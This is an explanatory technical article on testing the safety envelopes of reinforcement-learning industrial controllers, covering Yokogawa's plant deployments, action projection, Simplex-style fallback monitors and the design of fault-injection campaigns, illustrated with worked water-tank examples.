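# Testing the safety envelopes of learned industrial controllers by fault injection

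## What are learned industrial controllers, and what keeps them within safe limits?

Learned industrial controllers are programs that set a plant's valves, pumps and temperature targets using a rule learned from recorded data or in a simulation, whereas conventional controllers follow a rule that engineers wrote. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Chemical and gas plants now run such controllers, and Google has used them to cool data centres.

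Engineers cannot easily predict what a learned controller will do in every condition a plant may reach, so they add a safety envelope. The envelope consists of limits the plant must stay within, such as those on pressure, level or temperature, and the logic that enforces them. To test it by fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault, in simulation or in hardware, and observe whether the plant stays within its limits.

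### The feedback loop

Industrial control relies on a loop with four parts. A sensor measures some quantity in the plant, such as the level of liquid at the bottom of a distillation column. The controller compares that measurement with the setpoint, the value the operators want, and calculates a command. An actuator, usually a valve or a motor, carries out the command. The plant responds, the sensor measures the response, and the cycle repeats, often about once a second. Because the result of each cycle feeds into the next, an error in one part affects the whole loop. For example, if a level sensor reads too low, the controller keeps adding liquid to a column that is already full.

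Most conventional loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which calculates the actuator command *u* from the deviation *e* (the setpoint minus the measurement) as *u* = K₁*e* + K₂∫*e* d*t* + K₃ d*e*/d*t*. The first term responds to the present deviation, the second to the deviation accumulated over time, and the third to its rate of change. An engineer tunes the three constants to suit the plant.

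A basic PID loop uses one measurement to control one actuator. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, says this method handles several outside disturbances at once poorly, such as changes in the weather and in the raw material. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to adjust the setpoints of the PID loops. The company says this also works poorly in some conditions, such as rapid vaporisation and changes to the machinery. Where both methods fall short, experienced operators set the valves themselves.

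Reinforcement learning is meant for these leftover cases. The trained rule, called a policy, takes in many measurements together and returns commands for one or more actuators. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, usually written as E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ], where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Engineers express their goals through the reward, for example by giving some weight to a steady level and some to saving steam. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, who helped to develop Yokogawa's algorithm, said that "the key to reinforcement learning is how the reward function is designed."

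The flexibility of a learned controller makes its behaviour harder to predict. An engineer can use the three constants of a PID loop and a simple model of the plant to work out whether the loop will settle. A trained policy typically has far more numbers, none of which has a plain meaning, and good behaviour in training conditions does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

### Learned controllers in working plants

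The public record of Yokogawa's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), covers its development from theory to commercial product, but nearly all of that record comes from the company. Yokogawa and the Nara institute developed the algorithm in 2018. They tried it on a training rig of three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulation of an entire plant in 2020, then looked for a real plant to try it on.

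Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that belonged to JSR at the time and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, a raw material of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Changes in the weather disturbed the column, and automatic control could not keep the liquid level constant while also protecting quality and saving energy, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

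The engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. They then checked the controller's output against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. For a time, the operators entered its commands into the control system by hand. The engineers connected the controller to the valves only after these steps, and it ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

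The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. When ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) reported no problems and 40% less steam use than under manual control. As evidence of robustness, the announcement also said that the same control model remained in use after maintenance work had modified the plant. But Yokogawa's account of the project describes a new, more stable version of the model starting up in April 2022, after the shutdown. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so they only weakly support the idea that a trained controller can be used unchanged on an altered plant.

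Yokogawa then began to sell the method through a service, launched in February 2023, that lets customers without AI expertise build FKDPP models and install them on small controllers near the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023). At least some projects now also make the simulator differently. A diagram in PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025), a refining trade publication, shows software generating the simulator from two years of a plant's operating history. Such a simulator may match everyday operation closely, but two years of history will contain few serious faults, so it has little data from which to reproduce one.

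A larger installation followed in October 2025 at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated FKDPP controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with amine, a liquid that absorbs them. Yokogawa introduced the controllers in three phases. It reported initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less electricity use, with a detailed evaluation still under way (Yokogawa, 2025).

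Learned control is becoming a standard feature of CENTUM, Yokogawa's distributed control system, the network of computers from which operators run a plant. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a release with built-in AI functions, on sale from 19 November 2026. The details come from a less reliable source, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), which AI agents wrote and no person checked before publication. According to that article, FKDPP runs as a block inside the same field controller that executes the PID loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens. The release also adds a learned estimator that infers quantities such as a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows, so training can now affect the measurement as well as the command. Yokogawa (2025) reports delivering more than 30,000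 CENTUM systems since 1975. That total covers every generation of the product, so it indicates how far learned control could spread, but not how many plants use it today.

### The layers of protection

Yokogawa defines its "autonomous control AI" as able to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not met before. Something else has to cover the remainder. A plant can place several layers of protection between a bad command and an accident, and a single example will serve to follow them from the inside out. Suppose that a learned controller regulates the level at the bottom of a column by setting a drain valve. The target is 50% of the sensor's range and the level must stay below 80%. (The numbers are invented.)

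The first protective layer, action projection, uses a model of the plant to predict the effect of each action the learned controller proposes. Safe actions go to the valve unchanged, and an unsafe one is replaced with the nearest action that the model predicts to be safe. Finding that nearest action is a small optimisation problem, which the controller's software must solve in every cycle. For example, suppose the controller proposes opening the valve to 30%, which is harmless on most days, but the feed has surged. If the model predicts that any opening below 42% will let the level pass the limit, the valve is opened to 42% instead.

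Correction may not be enough, perhaps because the surge is larger than the model allows for. A monitor therefore tracks the measurements and switches from the learned controller to a fallback controller when necessary, say when the level passes 70% and is still rising. The fallback is a simple, well-understood substitute, such as a PID loop or a fixed shutdown sequence. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for this general design, in which a trusted monitor and fallback guard an untrusted controller during operation.

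At 75% an alarm sounds and the operators step in. They can stop the learned controller, move the valve by hand or cut the feed. The value of this layer depends on operators recognising trouble in time, which learned control may make harder. During the 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators called a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The staff later became comfortable with it. Both reactions matter for safety because operators who cannot tell an unusual good move from a bad one may intervene needlessly at first, and too late once they trust the controller.

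The last layer is the safety instrumented system. Its sensors, logic and valves are separate from those that run the process, and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. In the example, it shuts off the feed at 78%, just short of the limit. This is effective but expensive, because production stops and a restart may take many hours.

The published accounts of the Yokogawa deployments mostly describe the outer layers. At Yokkaichi the engineers kept the existing interlocks (devices that block an operation unless set conditions hold) and emergency shutdown equipment, and planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. The plant's staff explained that they can stop the AI and return to normal control if things go wrong. At Fadhili the company likewise connected the controllers to CENTUM to use the plant's existing safety functions. The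 accounts don't mention action projection.

Yokogawa lists "same safety as conventional systems" among the benefits of FKDPP, partly because it links directly to the existing control system. This argument is incomplete, because risk depends on how often the plant needs its shutdown system as well as how well that system responds. An unchanged shutdown system will respond as well as before, but if a learned controller saves energy by working closer to a limit, the plant may need the shutdown system more often, and it could fail each time.

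Safety layers that share a sensor can fail together, so counting the layers is not enough to judge the protection they provide. In many plants, the learned controller, the projection, the monitor and the alarm would all use the same level sensor. If that sensor sticks at 50%, all four receive a normal reading while the column fills, and only one of the five layers still provides protection.

### Faults, errors and failures

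Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though the words are near synonyms in everyday speech. A fault is a defect or disturbance that can lead to an error, such as the sensor sticking. An error is the resulting incorrect state inside the system. Here, the control software holds the value 50% while the true level is 65%. A failure occurs when the error reaches the boundary of the system and the system no longer does its job, which in this case means the column overfills. A fault can lie dormant without causing an error, as when the sensor sticks at 50% while the level happens to be 50%. An error need not lead to a failure if some layer catches it, and the purpose of the envelope is to prevent that failure.

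Whether a stuck sensor is a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the system boundary. The sensor's maker sees a failure of the product, while the engineer testing the safety envelope treats it as a fault and wants to know what happens as a result.

Fault injection starts the chain deliberately. In the 1970s, engineers did this by shorting connections on circuit boards and watching the effect. They later found that software could imitate many of the same faults. To test the column's envelope, an engineer might add a few lines of code between the simulated sensor and the controller to replace the live reading with a constant 50% at a chosen moment. The simulator still computes the true level, so the engineer can see whether and when each layer responds.

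It is hard for a plant to learn how a controller handles faults just by running it under close supervision, because faults rarely occur on their own. Suppose that a certain dangerous sensor fault occurs at random, on average once in ten years. The chance of seeing it at least once in an 840-hour trial is 1 − e^(−840/87,600), or about 1%, and in a full year it is still only about 10%. If the fault does occur, it occurs with one size and in one state of the plant, so engineers may learn little from it about the same fault during a feed surge.

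Past operating data can only partly fill the gap. The Yokkaichi engineers looked at what their controller would have done during earlier problems, which can expose an obviously bad command. But the recorded measurements resulted from what the human operators did at the time, so they do not show how the column would have responded if the controller had moved the valves differently.

The second difficulty is that parts of the envelope's own code rarely run. A loop that runs once a second completes about three million cycles in 35 days. If the learned controller is good, the projection leaves the command unchanged and the monitor takes no action in nearly all of those cycles. The instructions that correct a command may run only a handful of times, and those that hand control to the fallback may never run. The operating record could therefore be flawless even if those instructions contained a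 wrong sign or a mistyped threshold, and the better the learned controller performs, the longer such a defect can stay hidden. Fault injection makes those instructions run in a simulator, where an overfilled column does no damage, and lets engineers repeat the same fault at a different level, feed rate or moment.

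## How do action projection and fallback work, and what do they assume?

A few lines of arithmetic describe both layers, and a small water tank is enough to show what they do. The tank has a floor area of 2 m² and overflows at a level of 3.0 m. Water drains out at a steady 0.02 m³/s, and a learned controller sets the inflow *u*, anywhere from 0 to 0.04 m³/s, once every 10 seconds. In 10 seconds the volume changes by 10(*u* − 0.02) m³. Dividing by the floor area gives the change in the level *h*, which is 5(*u* − 0.02) m. With the inlet fully open the level rises by 0.1 m per cycle, and with the inlet closed it falls by 0.1 m. (The tank is invented.)

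### Projection as an optimisation

The tank's envelope keeps the level predicted for the next cycle at or below 2.9 m. If the learned controller proposes an inflow *u*₀, the projection solves this problem:

minimise (*u* − *u*₀)² subject to *h* + 5(*u* − 0.02) ≤ 2.9 and 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 0.04

Rearranging the first constraint gives *u* ≤ 0.02 + (2.9 − *h*)/5. At a level of 2.85 m, the largest safe inflow is 0.03 m³/s. The projection reduces a proposed inflow from 0.04 to 0.03 m³/s, which should bring the level to exactly 2.90 m, and leaves a proposed inflow of 0.025 m³/s unchanged. At 2.8 m or below, a fully open inlet is safe for one more cycle, so the projection does nothing. Above 2.9 m, it allows less inflow than outflow, so the level has to fall.

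*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. For a plant in state *x* and a proposed action *u*₀, the projection returns the action *u* that minimises ½‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to *s*(*x*, *u*) ≤ 0, where *s* collects the safety constraints and the double bars denote distance. The paper assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, which means that any blend of two safe actions is also safe. Otherwise two safe actions could be equally close to the proposal, and the problem would have no single answer. When a controller sets several actuators, the answer also depends on how engineers scale the distance. For instance, they must decide whether moving a valve by 5% is a smaller correction than moving a temperature target by 2°C.

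Looking one cycle ahead is enough for this tank because the inlet can close completely in any cycle. Many plants can't reverse an action that quickly. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a 100-litre hot-water tank whose inlet valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the outflow may be zero, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can close again. Their safeguard, called a shield, therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. They calculate such limits in advance by treating control as a game in which an opponent picks the worst inflow and outflow that the plant model allows. The shield forbids any action after which the opponent could force an overflow. Even for this simple tank, the game has 602 states.

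Plants with many continuous quantities need other methods. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) surveys the common ones. A control barrier function is a formula whose value is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The projection limits how fast that value may fall, and tightens the limit as the plant nears the edge. A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of future actions that ends in a region known to be safe. It applies only the first action and repeats the search in the next cycle.

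### Replacement and masking

Projection is one of three ways to keep an unsafe proposed action from reaching the plant. Action replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one, such as a randomly chosen safe action or a fallback controller's command. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the learned controller chooses.

Suppose the tank level is 2.85 m and the controller requests an inflow of 0.04 m³/s. Projection applies 0.03 m³/s, and the level rises to 2.90 m. Replacing the action with a closed inlet applies 0, and the level drops to 2.75 m. Random replacement could apply anything from 0 to 0.03 m³/s. Under masking, the controller can't select an inflow above 0.03 m³/s.

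Masking is easiest when the controller picks from a short list of actions, because software can check each one and remove those that are unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in small simulated grid worlds, with a shield computed once before training. A valve that can take any position has no such list. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) proposes shrinking the controller's whole output range to fit inside the safe range, but its formula requires both ranges to have the same centre. This would work badly in the tank, where the full range is centred on 0.02. At 2.85 m, the method could allow only inflows from 0.01 to 0.03, so the controller could not close the inlet as the tank filled up. At 2.9 m, it could allow only 0.02.

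Krasowski and colleagues also compared the three approaches in simulation, on balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor restricted to a vertical plane. They trained controllers with five reinforcement-learning algorithms, ten times each from different random starting points, and gave all three approaches the same set of safe states. The protected controllers never broke the limits, while the unprotected ones continued to do so even after their training had settled. On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than the other two. Projection did markedly worse than replacement when the training reward ignored corrections. Adding a penalty for each correction improved both projection and replacement, and raised their rewards above the average of the unprotected controllers.

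On this evidence, Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection. It intervened more often than replacement and was harder to program, and small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. When that happened, they had to reuse an earlier solution or use a fallback controller. In the tank example, the only inflow that satisfies the constraint at a level of exactly 3.0 m is zero, so a rounding error in the wrong direction leaves no permitted inflow. They also noticed that projection puts the corrected action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves only a narrow range of safe actions in the next cycle. After the correction at 2.85 m, for example, the largest safe inflow falls from 0.03 to 0.02. They say projection may still be the best choice for engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller for their plant.

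This advice may not carry over to process plants. In a balancing task, the safest state also earns the most reward, so a large correction towards the middle loses little reward. A plant often makes more money near a limit, and abruptly closing an inlet can upset the equipment downstream. Projection has an advantage there because it makes the smallest correction that is safe according to the model. Markgraf and colleagues describe it as particularly common in continuous control. But the numerical failures matter wherever engineers use it. A projection that sometimes returns no answer needs a backup mechanism, and a test should force that case to occur.

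### How projection affects what the controller learns

A controller trained with action projection can come to depend on it. In the tank at 2.85 m, proposals of 0.031 and 0.04 both become 0.03, so they lead to the same level and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Training therefore doesn't favor 0.031, the nearly safe proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues pointed out that unsafe proposals may become part of the best policy, so the shield would have to stay on for as long as the controller runs.

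An experiment in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) shows how strong this dependence can be. The researchers trained controllers to balance a pendulum, using two algorithms and a million time steps for each. In one version, they replaced every dangerous action the controller proposed with a safe one and continued training with the safe action. In the other, they gave a large penalty for a dangerous proposal and ended the run. They then tested the controllers from 1,000 random starting positions, stopping a run whenever the controller proposed a dangerous action. The controllers trained with replacement did so in all 1,000 runs, while those trained with penalties never did. The penalty may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions also differed in other ways, but the result fits the benefit from penalties that Krasowski and colleagues found.

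Markgraf and colleagues tested penalties that grow with the size of the correction on four simulated tasks, including managing a building's temperature and electricity costs. The penalties usually helped, though not on every task. They also tried building the projection into the controller so that training could account directly for each correction. Some of these training runs failed to converge until they added a penalty or a similar term, and the improved versions took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as ordinary projection.

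How a controller was trained therefore matters for fault injection. One trained without penalties may propose actions beyond the limit in every cycle, so that only the projection keeps the plant within it. A wrong sensor reading would then weaken the only safeguard. Engineers can check for this reliance by recording both the raw proposals and the corrected commands. If the two often differ in normal operation, the controller is relying on the projection.

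### The fallback and the recoverable set

The usual design for handing over control is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to the problem of trying out new controllers and updating control software on systems where a failure would be dangerous. In an industrial plant, its three parts would be the learned controller, the fallback controller and the monitor.

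*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a formula with two cases. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed action would produce one step later. If that state is in the safe set, the proposed action goes to the plant unchanged. Otherwise, the fallback's action replaces it. Unlike projection, this rule cannot partly correct an action. Its advantage is that engineers need to show only that one simple controller works, and the system does not have to search for the best correction in every cycle.

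The safe set has to be smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The recoverable set contains only the states from which the fallback can still keep the plant within its limits. Phan and colleagues define it as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and in which the fallback's next action always leads to another state in the set. From any state in this set, the fallback can therefore keep the plant safe indefinitely.

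The recoverable set depends on the fallback. Suppose the tank's fallback closes the inlet at once. The level then starts to fall, so every level up to 3.0 m is recoverable. (A real fallback would have to reopen the inlet later, or the tank would run dry.) Now suppose the fallback reduces the inflow by only 0.01 m³/s per cycle to protect the pipes. If it takes over when the inlet is fully open, the level rises another 0.05 m before it stops, so the recoverable set ends at 2.95 m. Replacing the first fallback with the second without updating the monitor would therefore weaken the envelope, even if the learned controller stayed the same.

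In some systems the fallback cannot undo what has already happened. Phan and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its fallback switches off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin already in the body, so they had to simulate the patient's future blood sugar to find out whether a state was recoverable. A chemical reactor has the same problem, because closing the feed valve does not remove the reactants inside.

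The monitor must trip while the plant is still in the recoverable set, since outside it the fallback may fail even if it works perfectly. It also has to allow for what can happen between two checks. A common method, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on the fastest possible rate of change and the length of a time step. The tank's level can rise by at most 0.01 m/s, which comes to 0.1 m in a 10-second cycle. With the fallback that closes the inlet at once, the monitor should therefore trip at 2.9 m. This is also where the projection's limit comes from. When the projection works as intended the level never passes 2.9 m, so a reading above that is a sign that something has gone wrong. (The margin does not yet include any delay in the switch itself.)

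A fixed margin is simple, but it can cause what engineers call a nuisance trip, a switch to the fallback when the plant is in no danger. For example, if the tank stands at 2.91 m and the learned controller has already closed the inlet, the monitor trips even though the level is about to fall. Predicting the effect of the action the controller actually proposes would avoid this, since the predicted level is 2.81 m, but the monitor would then depend on the plant model as well as the measurement.

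A system of this kind has already saved a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues recount how a student flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student did not respond to cockpit warnings or radio calls from the instructor. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller was a person, but the logic is the same because the monitor could work without determining why the commands were bad.

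After the fallback takes over, either a person or an automatic rule must decide when to return control to the learned controller. In the original Simplex design, the untrusted controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. An automatic return keeps the plant productive, but if the learned controller soon repeats its mistake, control can switch back and forth between the two. Hess and colleagues call this chattering, and in a plant it could wear out a valve. They note that projection with a barrier function avoids chattering by acting earlier and more gently. In their example, a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². By their formulas, a filter that switches to full braking at the last moment does so 3.6 m from the obstacle, while the barrier function starts to slow the vehicle at 6.6 m.

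Phan and colleagues reduced chattering in another way, by making the condition for returning control to the learned controller stricter than the condition for taking it away. They simulated a small wheeled robot whose fallback applies the brakes. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 m away in the next step, and the learned controller regains control only when the distance is at least 0.81 m. Their neural version of Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the fallback is in charge. At each step, software works out what the learned controller would have done, simulates the result and penalises dangerous choices. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. The researchers then tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 starting positions. After retraining, the number of runs that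 would have triggered the fallback fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

Retraining during operation is harder to accept in a plant, because the plant no longer runs the controller that engineers tested. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers need not repeat the safety proof when the learned controller changes, since the proof concerns only the monitor and the fallback. This is correct for the proof, but earlier fault-injection results may no longer apply, because a retrained controller may take the plant to different levels, temperatures and flow rates, where the sensors or the model could be less accurate.

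### What the guarantee assumes

The safety guarantee is inductive. If the tank level is at or below 2.9 m now, the projection chooses an inflow that keeps it there for the next cycle, when the same reasoning applies. The argument is mathematically sound, but it relies on six assumptions about the plant and its equipment, all of which must hold in every cycle in which the envelope is needed.

The measured state must be accurate. If the sensor reads too low, the projection accepts a dangerous inflow as safe. Researchers often set this problem aside. Hess and colleagues assume a perfectly measured state to concentrate on other disturbances, and Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the plant's full state. Krasowski and colleagues allow for measurement error, but only within known bounds.

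The model must also be accurate enough that the margin covers its errors. Suppose that sediment cuts the tank's outflow to 0.01 m³/s while the model still uses 0.02. At 2.85 m the projection allows an inflow of 0.03, and the level reaches 2.95 m instead of 2.90 m. In the next cycle the projection starts from the new reading and allows only 0.01, so the level stays at 2.95 m. Because each cycle begins with a fresh measurement, the error does not build up. Even a completely blocked outlet would raise the level only to 3.0 m, which uses up the whole margin. More complex plants need the same kind of allowance, and engineers usually provide it by designing for every disturbance up to a stated size. The guarantee does not cover larger disturbances. Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit for their shield, whose proof covers only plants that behave as the model permits.

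The calculation also assumes that the actuator delivers the commanded action. Once the software commands an inflow of 0.03 m³/s, the calculation treats that as the actual inflow, although the valve may be slow, stuck or already at its limit. Hobbs and colleagues account for known limits by considering only commands that the actuator can carry out. This works for the limits in the design documents, but a fault can impose new limits that the calculation doesn't include.

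A safe action must exist, and a good model does not guarantee one. If a faulty valve on a second supply line lets an extra 0.03 m³/s into the tank, more water enters than leaves even with the main inlet closed, and the level rises by 0.05 m per cycle. No permitted command can stop the rise, so better software would not help. The envelope can only raise an alarm and rely on the outer layers of protection.

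The computation must finish in time. This is trivial for the tank, because the projection only compares the proposal with a limit. With more actuators and simple plant behaviour, the projection is usually a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. Hess and colleagues warn that predictive filters for nonlinear plants are more demanding, and that worst-case computing time and solver reliability are difficulties. Programmers can easily overlook the choice of what the software does after a missed deadline. If it repeats the last command, and that command fully opened the inlet, the tank can go from 2.9 m to the point of overflow in one cycle.

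Finally, the installed fallback must work as designed. The recoverable set is based on that design, so it is wrong if the fallback has a faulty setting or lacks power when it is needed. A shared valve is as dangerous as a shared sensor, because if the tank's only inlet valve sticks open, the fallback can't close it any more than the learned controller can.

Hess and colleagues express the combined effect of these assumptions as the probability that a critical event becomes uncontrollable. Under ideal conditions, a safety filter reduces this probability to zero. They conclude that in practice, because models and measurements are imperfect, the filter can only lower it. They add that proving a safe set correct may take as much work as validating the controller it protects. How much the filter lowers the probability depends on how the envelope behaves when an assumption fails. This cannot be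 determined from the proof, so each assumption suggests a fault to inject.

| Assumption | Fault that would break it | Example in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The measured state is right | A sensor that is biased, drifting, frozen or delayed | The level gauge sticks while the water rises |
| The model is right | A change in the plant that the model leaves out | Sediment narrows the outlet |
| The commanded action is delivered | An actuator that is saturated, slow or stuck | The inlet valve stays open after a command to close |
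| A safe action exists | A disturbance too large for the actuators to counter | A second supply line lets in more than 0.02 m³/s |
| The computation finishes in time | A solver that fails or a processor that is overloaded | No new command is ready when the 10-second cycle ends |
| The fallback works | A wrong setting, a loss of power or a failed part that both controllers share | The fallback sends its command to the wrong valve |

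## How is a fault-injection campaign designed?

A fault-injection campaign is a planned set of test runs. To test an inlet valve that sticks open, for example, engineers decide in advance how far open it sticks, when and for how long, how full the tank is at that moment, and which results count as a pass or a failure.

The University of Virginia developed a six-step method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described in the NRC's *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012). Engineers set the goals of the safety analysis, choose between physical and simulated injection, calculate how many runs the statistics require, select fault models, define the operating conditions and inject the faults. The method also suits learned controllers because it treats any controller as a box with inputs, internal states and outputs.

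A campaign's purpose affects most of the later choices. To check suspected weak points, engineers pick a few specific faults and repeat them exactly after each design change. To estimate how often the envelope handles a fault successfully, they need a large sample that resembles the faults the plant will have. Neither kind of campaign measures how often faults occur. The NRC method takes that rate from field records.

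### From hazards to faults

Most plants already have a hazard analysis that can supply a first list of faults. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through the plant section by section and combines guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" with quantities such as flow and level. For the tank, the team would identify a blocked outlet, a stuck inlet valve and a gauge that reads too low as possible causes of "more level". In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team starts from the components instead, listing how each one can fail and tracing the consequences. The inlet valve, for example, could stick open, stick closed, leak or move slowly.

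An analysis written when operators set the valve by hand will not cover failures in the envelope's own software, such as a projection that finds no answer, or in the learned controller, such as an output that is not a number. Engineers can fill this gap by listing what would break each of the six assumptions behind the safety guarantee.

Knowledge of the plant also shortens the list. Moradi, Van Acker and Denil (2023), in *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, recommend keeping each false value within the signal's real range. In their model of a car's cruise control, the speed signal runs from 0 to 30 m/s, so a false value of 500 m/s would be easy to reject and reveal little about the controller. But a broken wire in a plant can produce an impossible reading, so at least one such fault belongs on the list.

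A fault model then describes each fault by type, place, size, start time and duration. Sensor faults, for example, can be written as equations. Let *x*(*t*) be the true level, *y*(*t*) the reading and *t*₀ the fault's start time. A biased gauge with a fault of size *b* gives *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *b*. A drifting gauge gives *y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *r*(*t* − *t*₀), so the error grows at the rate *r*. A frozen gauge keeps giving *x*(*t*₀), and a delayed one gives *x*(*t* − *τ*), the level *τ* seconds earlier.

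Faults can be permanent, transient (lasting a short time) or intermittent (coming and going). The NRC report cites an estimate that 80% of faults in computer systems are transient, such as a flipped bit in memory. A plant's campaign needs a larger share of permanent faults than computer systems have, because a fouled gauge or a jammed valve usually stays that way until someone repairs it.

### Where to inject

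The same physical fault can affect each layer of the envelope differently, so engineers must choose an injection point that matches the fault they want to simulate. A failed gauge gives a wrong reading to every layer that relies on it. If one network link fails, the projection may receive an old reading while the monitor receives the correct one. An engineer who changes only the projection's input has therefore simulated a link failure, even if the test plan lists it as a gauge failure.

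At the policy output, engineers replace the learned controller's proposed actions with their own, such as fully opening the inlet in every cycle. This tests the projection thoroughly even when the controller's own actions are rarely dangerous. In the projection solver, they can make the calculation finish late, return no answer or return a wrong one. On the network, they can delay, drop or repeat messages.

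Engineers have to inject an actuator fault after the last piece of software. If they imitate a stuck valve by changing the proposal before it reaches the projection, the projection will correct the change. A fault in the fallback has no effect until the monitor trips, so the run needs a second fault that causes a trip, or a command that forces one.

### Faults, activations, readouts and measures

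The NRC method builds on a scheme that Jean Arlat and colleagues published in 1990. It describes a campaign by four sets, whose initials spell FARM:

- **Faults** are the faults to inject, such as a gauge that freezes at 2.5 m for 60 seconds.
- **Activations** are the conditions under which the fault acts. For the tank, these are the starting level, the outflow and the learned controller's proposals.
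- **Readouts** are what the engineers record in each cycle, including the true level, the reading, the proposed and corrected inflows, the valve position and the state of the monitor.
- **Measures** are the results they calculate from many runs, such as the share of faults the envelope handled.

A single run combines one fault, one activation and the resulting readouts. The activation determines whether a frozen gauge stays dormant or causes an overflow, but engineers can easily neglect it because the list of faults looks complete without it. The NRC report recommends a test period with a start-up, a light workload, a heavy workload and a short light one, with most of the faults in the middle two phases. Under a light workload, a transient fault is more likely to disappear before it has any effect. A plant with a learned controller should also have runs during feed surges and product changes,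 when the projection is most likely to need to correct the controller's actions.

### Pass and fail rules

Suppose the tank's level peaks at 2.97 m during a run. The tank hasn't overflowed, but the level has exceeded the envelope's 2.9 m limit. If engineers see this result before they have a rule for whether it counts as a failure, they will be tempted to choose the rule that suits them.

In *Test case 4* from VALU3S, a European research project on testing automated systems, the tester runs a motor controller or its simulated model, starts monitoring, causes at least one serious fault and keeps it active. The controller should enter its fallback state and order the motor to a safe state. This pattern is useful, but the expected result concerns only the order, so the test would still pass if the motor ignored the order or the controller took an hour to send it. A better rule for the tank would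 require the inlet to be closed within a stated time and the true level to stay below 3.0 m throughout.

The rules also need to penalise unnecessary trips. Otherwise an envelope that keeps the inlet permanently closed would pass every overflow test.

Each run must also be long enough for the fault's effects to appear. If the gauge freezes at 2.0 m while the inlet is fully open, the tank overflows after 100 seconds. With an inflow of 0.021 m³/s, only slightly more than the outflow, the tank takes 2,000 seconds to overflow. Both cases would pass if the run stopped after a minute. The NRC report advises basing the observation time on what is known about the speed of the plant and its fault detection, with trial runs if necessary.

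### Selecting the runs

Even a simple tank allows a large number of tests. Suppose engineers consider eight types of fault, four sizes, three durations, four starting levels and three outflows. Testing every combination takes 8 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 1,152 runs. A simulator can finish them quickly, but on real control hardware, at half an hour each, they would take 24 days. Testing two faults at a time would require 54,720 runs, or more than three years on the same hardware.

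A grid can also miss faults that fall between its points. If every fault starts at a multiple of 10 seconds, it always coincides with the start of a control cycle. The campaign then never includes a valve that jams one second after a new command, nine seconds before the software's next reading.

Pairwise selection includes every pair of values for any two factors at least once, and 32 runs are enough to do this, compared with 1,152 for the full grid. But it can miss failures that require three conditions together. If the tank overflows only when the gauge freezes, the freeze is long and the outflow is low, the 32 runs will include every two of these conditions together but may never include all three.

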